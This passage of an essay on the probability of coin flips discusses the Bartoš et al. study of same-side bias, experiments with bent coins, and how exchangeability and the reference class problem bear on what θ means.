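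The experiment does refute Cramér's claim, but the table rules out only a θ that belongs to the lid regardless of how it is tossed. Each way of tossing gave its own frequency, and Jaynes could tell in advance which side each would favour. Somebody who watched 50 tosses of the lid spinning on its edge could predict the next 50 very well.

### Three hundred and fifty thousand flips

Bartoš and colleagues tested the 51 per cent prediction. Five students made about 15,000 flips each for their bachelor's theses, 35 people joined "marathons" of up to 12 hours, and seven more answered a call on Twitter. The participants filmed themselves flipping in sequences of 100, starting each sequence from a randomly chosen side. They caught the coin in the hand, wrote down the side that was up, and started the next flip from that side.

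The coins landed on the side they started from in 178,079 of 350,757 tosses, about 2,700 more than an even split, or nine standard deviations. Heads exceeded an even split by only 42, well within one standard deviation. The chance of a same-side landing varied between people with an estimated standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the chance of heads between coins.

The wobble theory never predicts a same-side rate below 50 per cent, and everyone who scored below that was within two standard deviations of it. By the formula above, the highest rate, 60 per cent, needs an axis tilted by nearly 30 degrees. Someone who informally replicated the study noticed that people with extreme rates had visibly worse technique. Without the four highest scorers, the overall rate is 50.6 per cent.

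Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the rate began at about 51.5 per cent and that around 10,000 flips, or ten hours, might remove nearly all of the bias. They can't rule out tiredness or wandering attention as the cause of the decline. The flippers also knew the hypothesis, so some could have flipped in a way that favoured it, though the researchers think this unlikely.

The results of two earlier experimenters show how much the thrower matters. Janet Larwood started every flip heads up and got 10,231 heads in 20,000 flips, more than three standard deviations above half. Priscilla Ku started every flip tails up and got 10,014 tails in 20,000, a fifth of a standard deviation above half.

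### Bent coins

The shape of the object can matter too. *How to create an unfair coin and prove it with math* describes seven coins that the author bent by different amounts and flipped 100 times each, with every flip rising at least a foot and spinning well. From the straightest to the most bent, they gave 53, 55, 49, 41, 39, 27 and 0 heads. The author saw the first clear bias in the coin with 41 heads, which was bent almost 90 degrees, but this is weak evidence because 41 is less than two standard deviations below 50. The last two coins were clearly biased. *Bent Coins for a Twisted Mind* (Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, 2017) reports a similar experiment with progressively bent coins that landed on a soft mat. Again, only sharp bends had a clear effect, and the side hidden inside the bend came up more often.

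The jar lid and the bent coins support the earlier point that θ belongs to an object together with a way of flipping it. This fits the propensity account if the tendency belongs to the whole arrangement, and the frequency account once we specify which flips count. It doesn't answer the objection that the conditions of each launch determine how the object lands, and Lewis himself thought that a world with deterministic laws has no chances except 0 and 1.

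### Recording the starting side

Whether flips are exchangeable depends on what a person knows about them. Suppose the participant with the 60 per cent rate flips a coin twice, choosing the starting side at random each time and telling nobody. For an observer, heads then tails and tails then heads each have a probability of 0.25, so the order doesn't matter. If the observer learns that the first flip started heads up and the second tails up, heads then tails has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and tails then heads has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The flips are no longer exchangeable for this observer, even though the coin and the thrower are the same, and no distribution for a single θ reproduces these beliefs.

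In the study by Bartoš and colleagues, each flip started from the side on which the last one landed, so the list of results also records the starting sides. In the running data, H H T H H H T H T H, three of the nine flips after the first landed on the side they started from. If the same counts had come as seven heads followed by three tails, eight of the nine would have. The second order is 7.6 times as probable as the first for the 60 per cent participant, and 1.17 times as probable for someone with the average rate. The counts h and t are therefore no longer sufficient, even for someone who knows the participant's rate.

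Classical methods are affected too. In a long chain of such flips by the 60 per cent participant, the share of heads still settles at one half, but its variance is 1.5 times what the usual formula gives, so an ordinary 95 per cent interval would contain one half only about 89 per cent of the time.

Both schools can fix this by separately counting flips that start heads up and flips that start tails up, and estimating a chance of heads for each group. De Finetti extended the theorem to such cases under the name of partial exchangeability. But a person's flips also change with practice, so anyone who knows their order still has a reason to treat early and late flips differently.

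θ changes as the description of the flip becomes more detailed. It is 0.500 if the starting side is unknown. It is about 0.508 if the coin starts heads up and nothing is known about the thrower, and 0.601 if the thrower is the most biased participant. It is 1 or 0 if the launch is known exactly. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such descriptions the reference class problem. Someone who has seen 7 heads in 10 flips and wants to predict the eleventh has to decide which of these descriptions the eleventh flip shares with the first ten.
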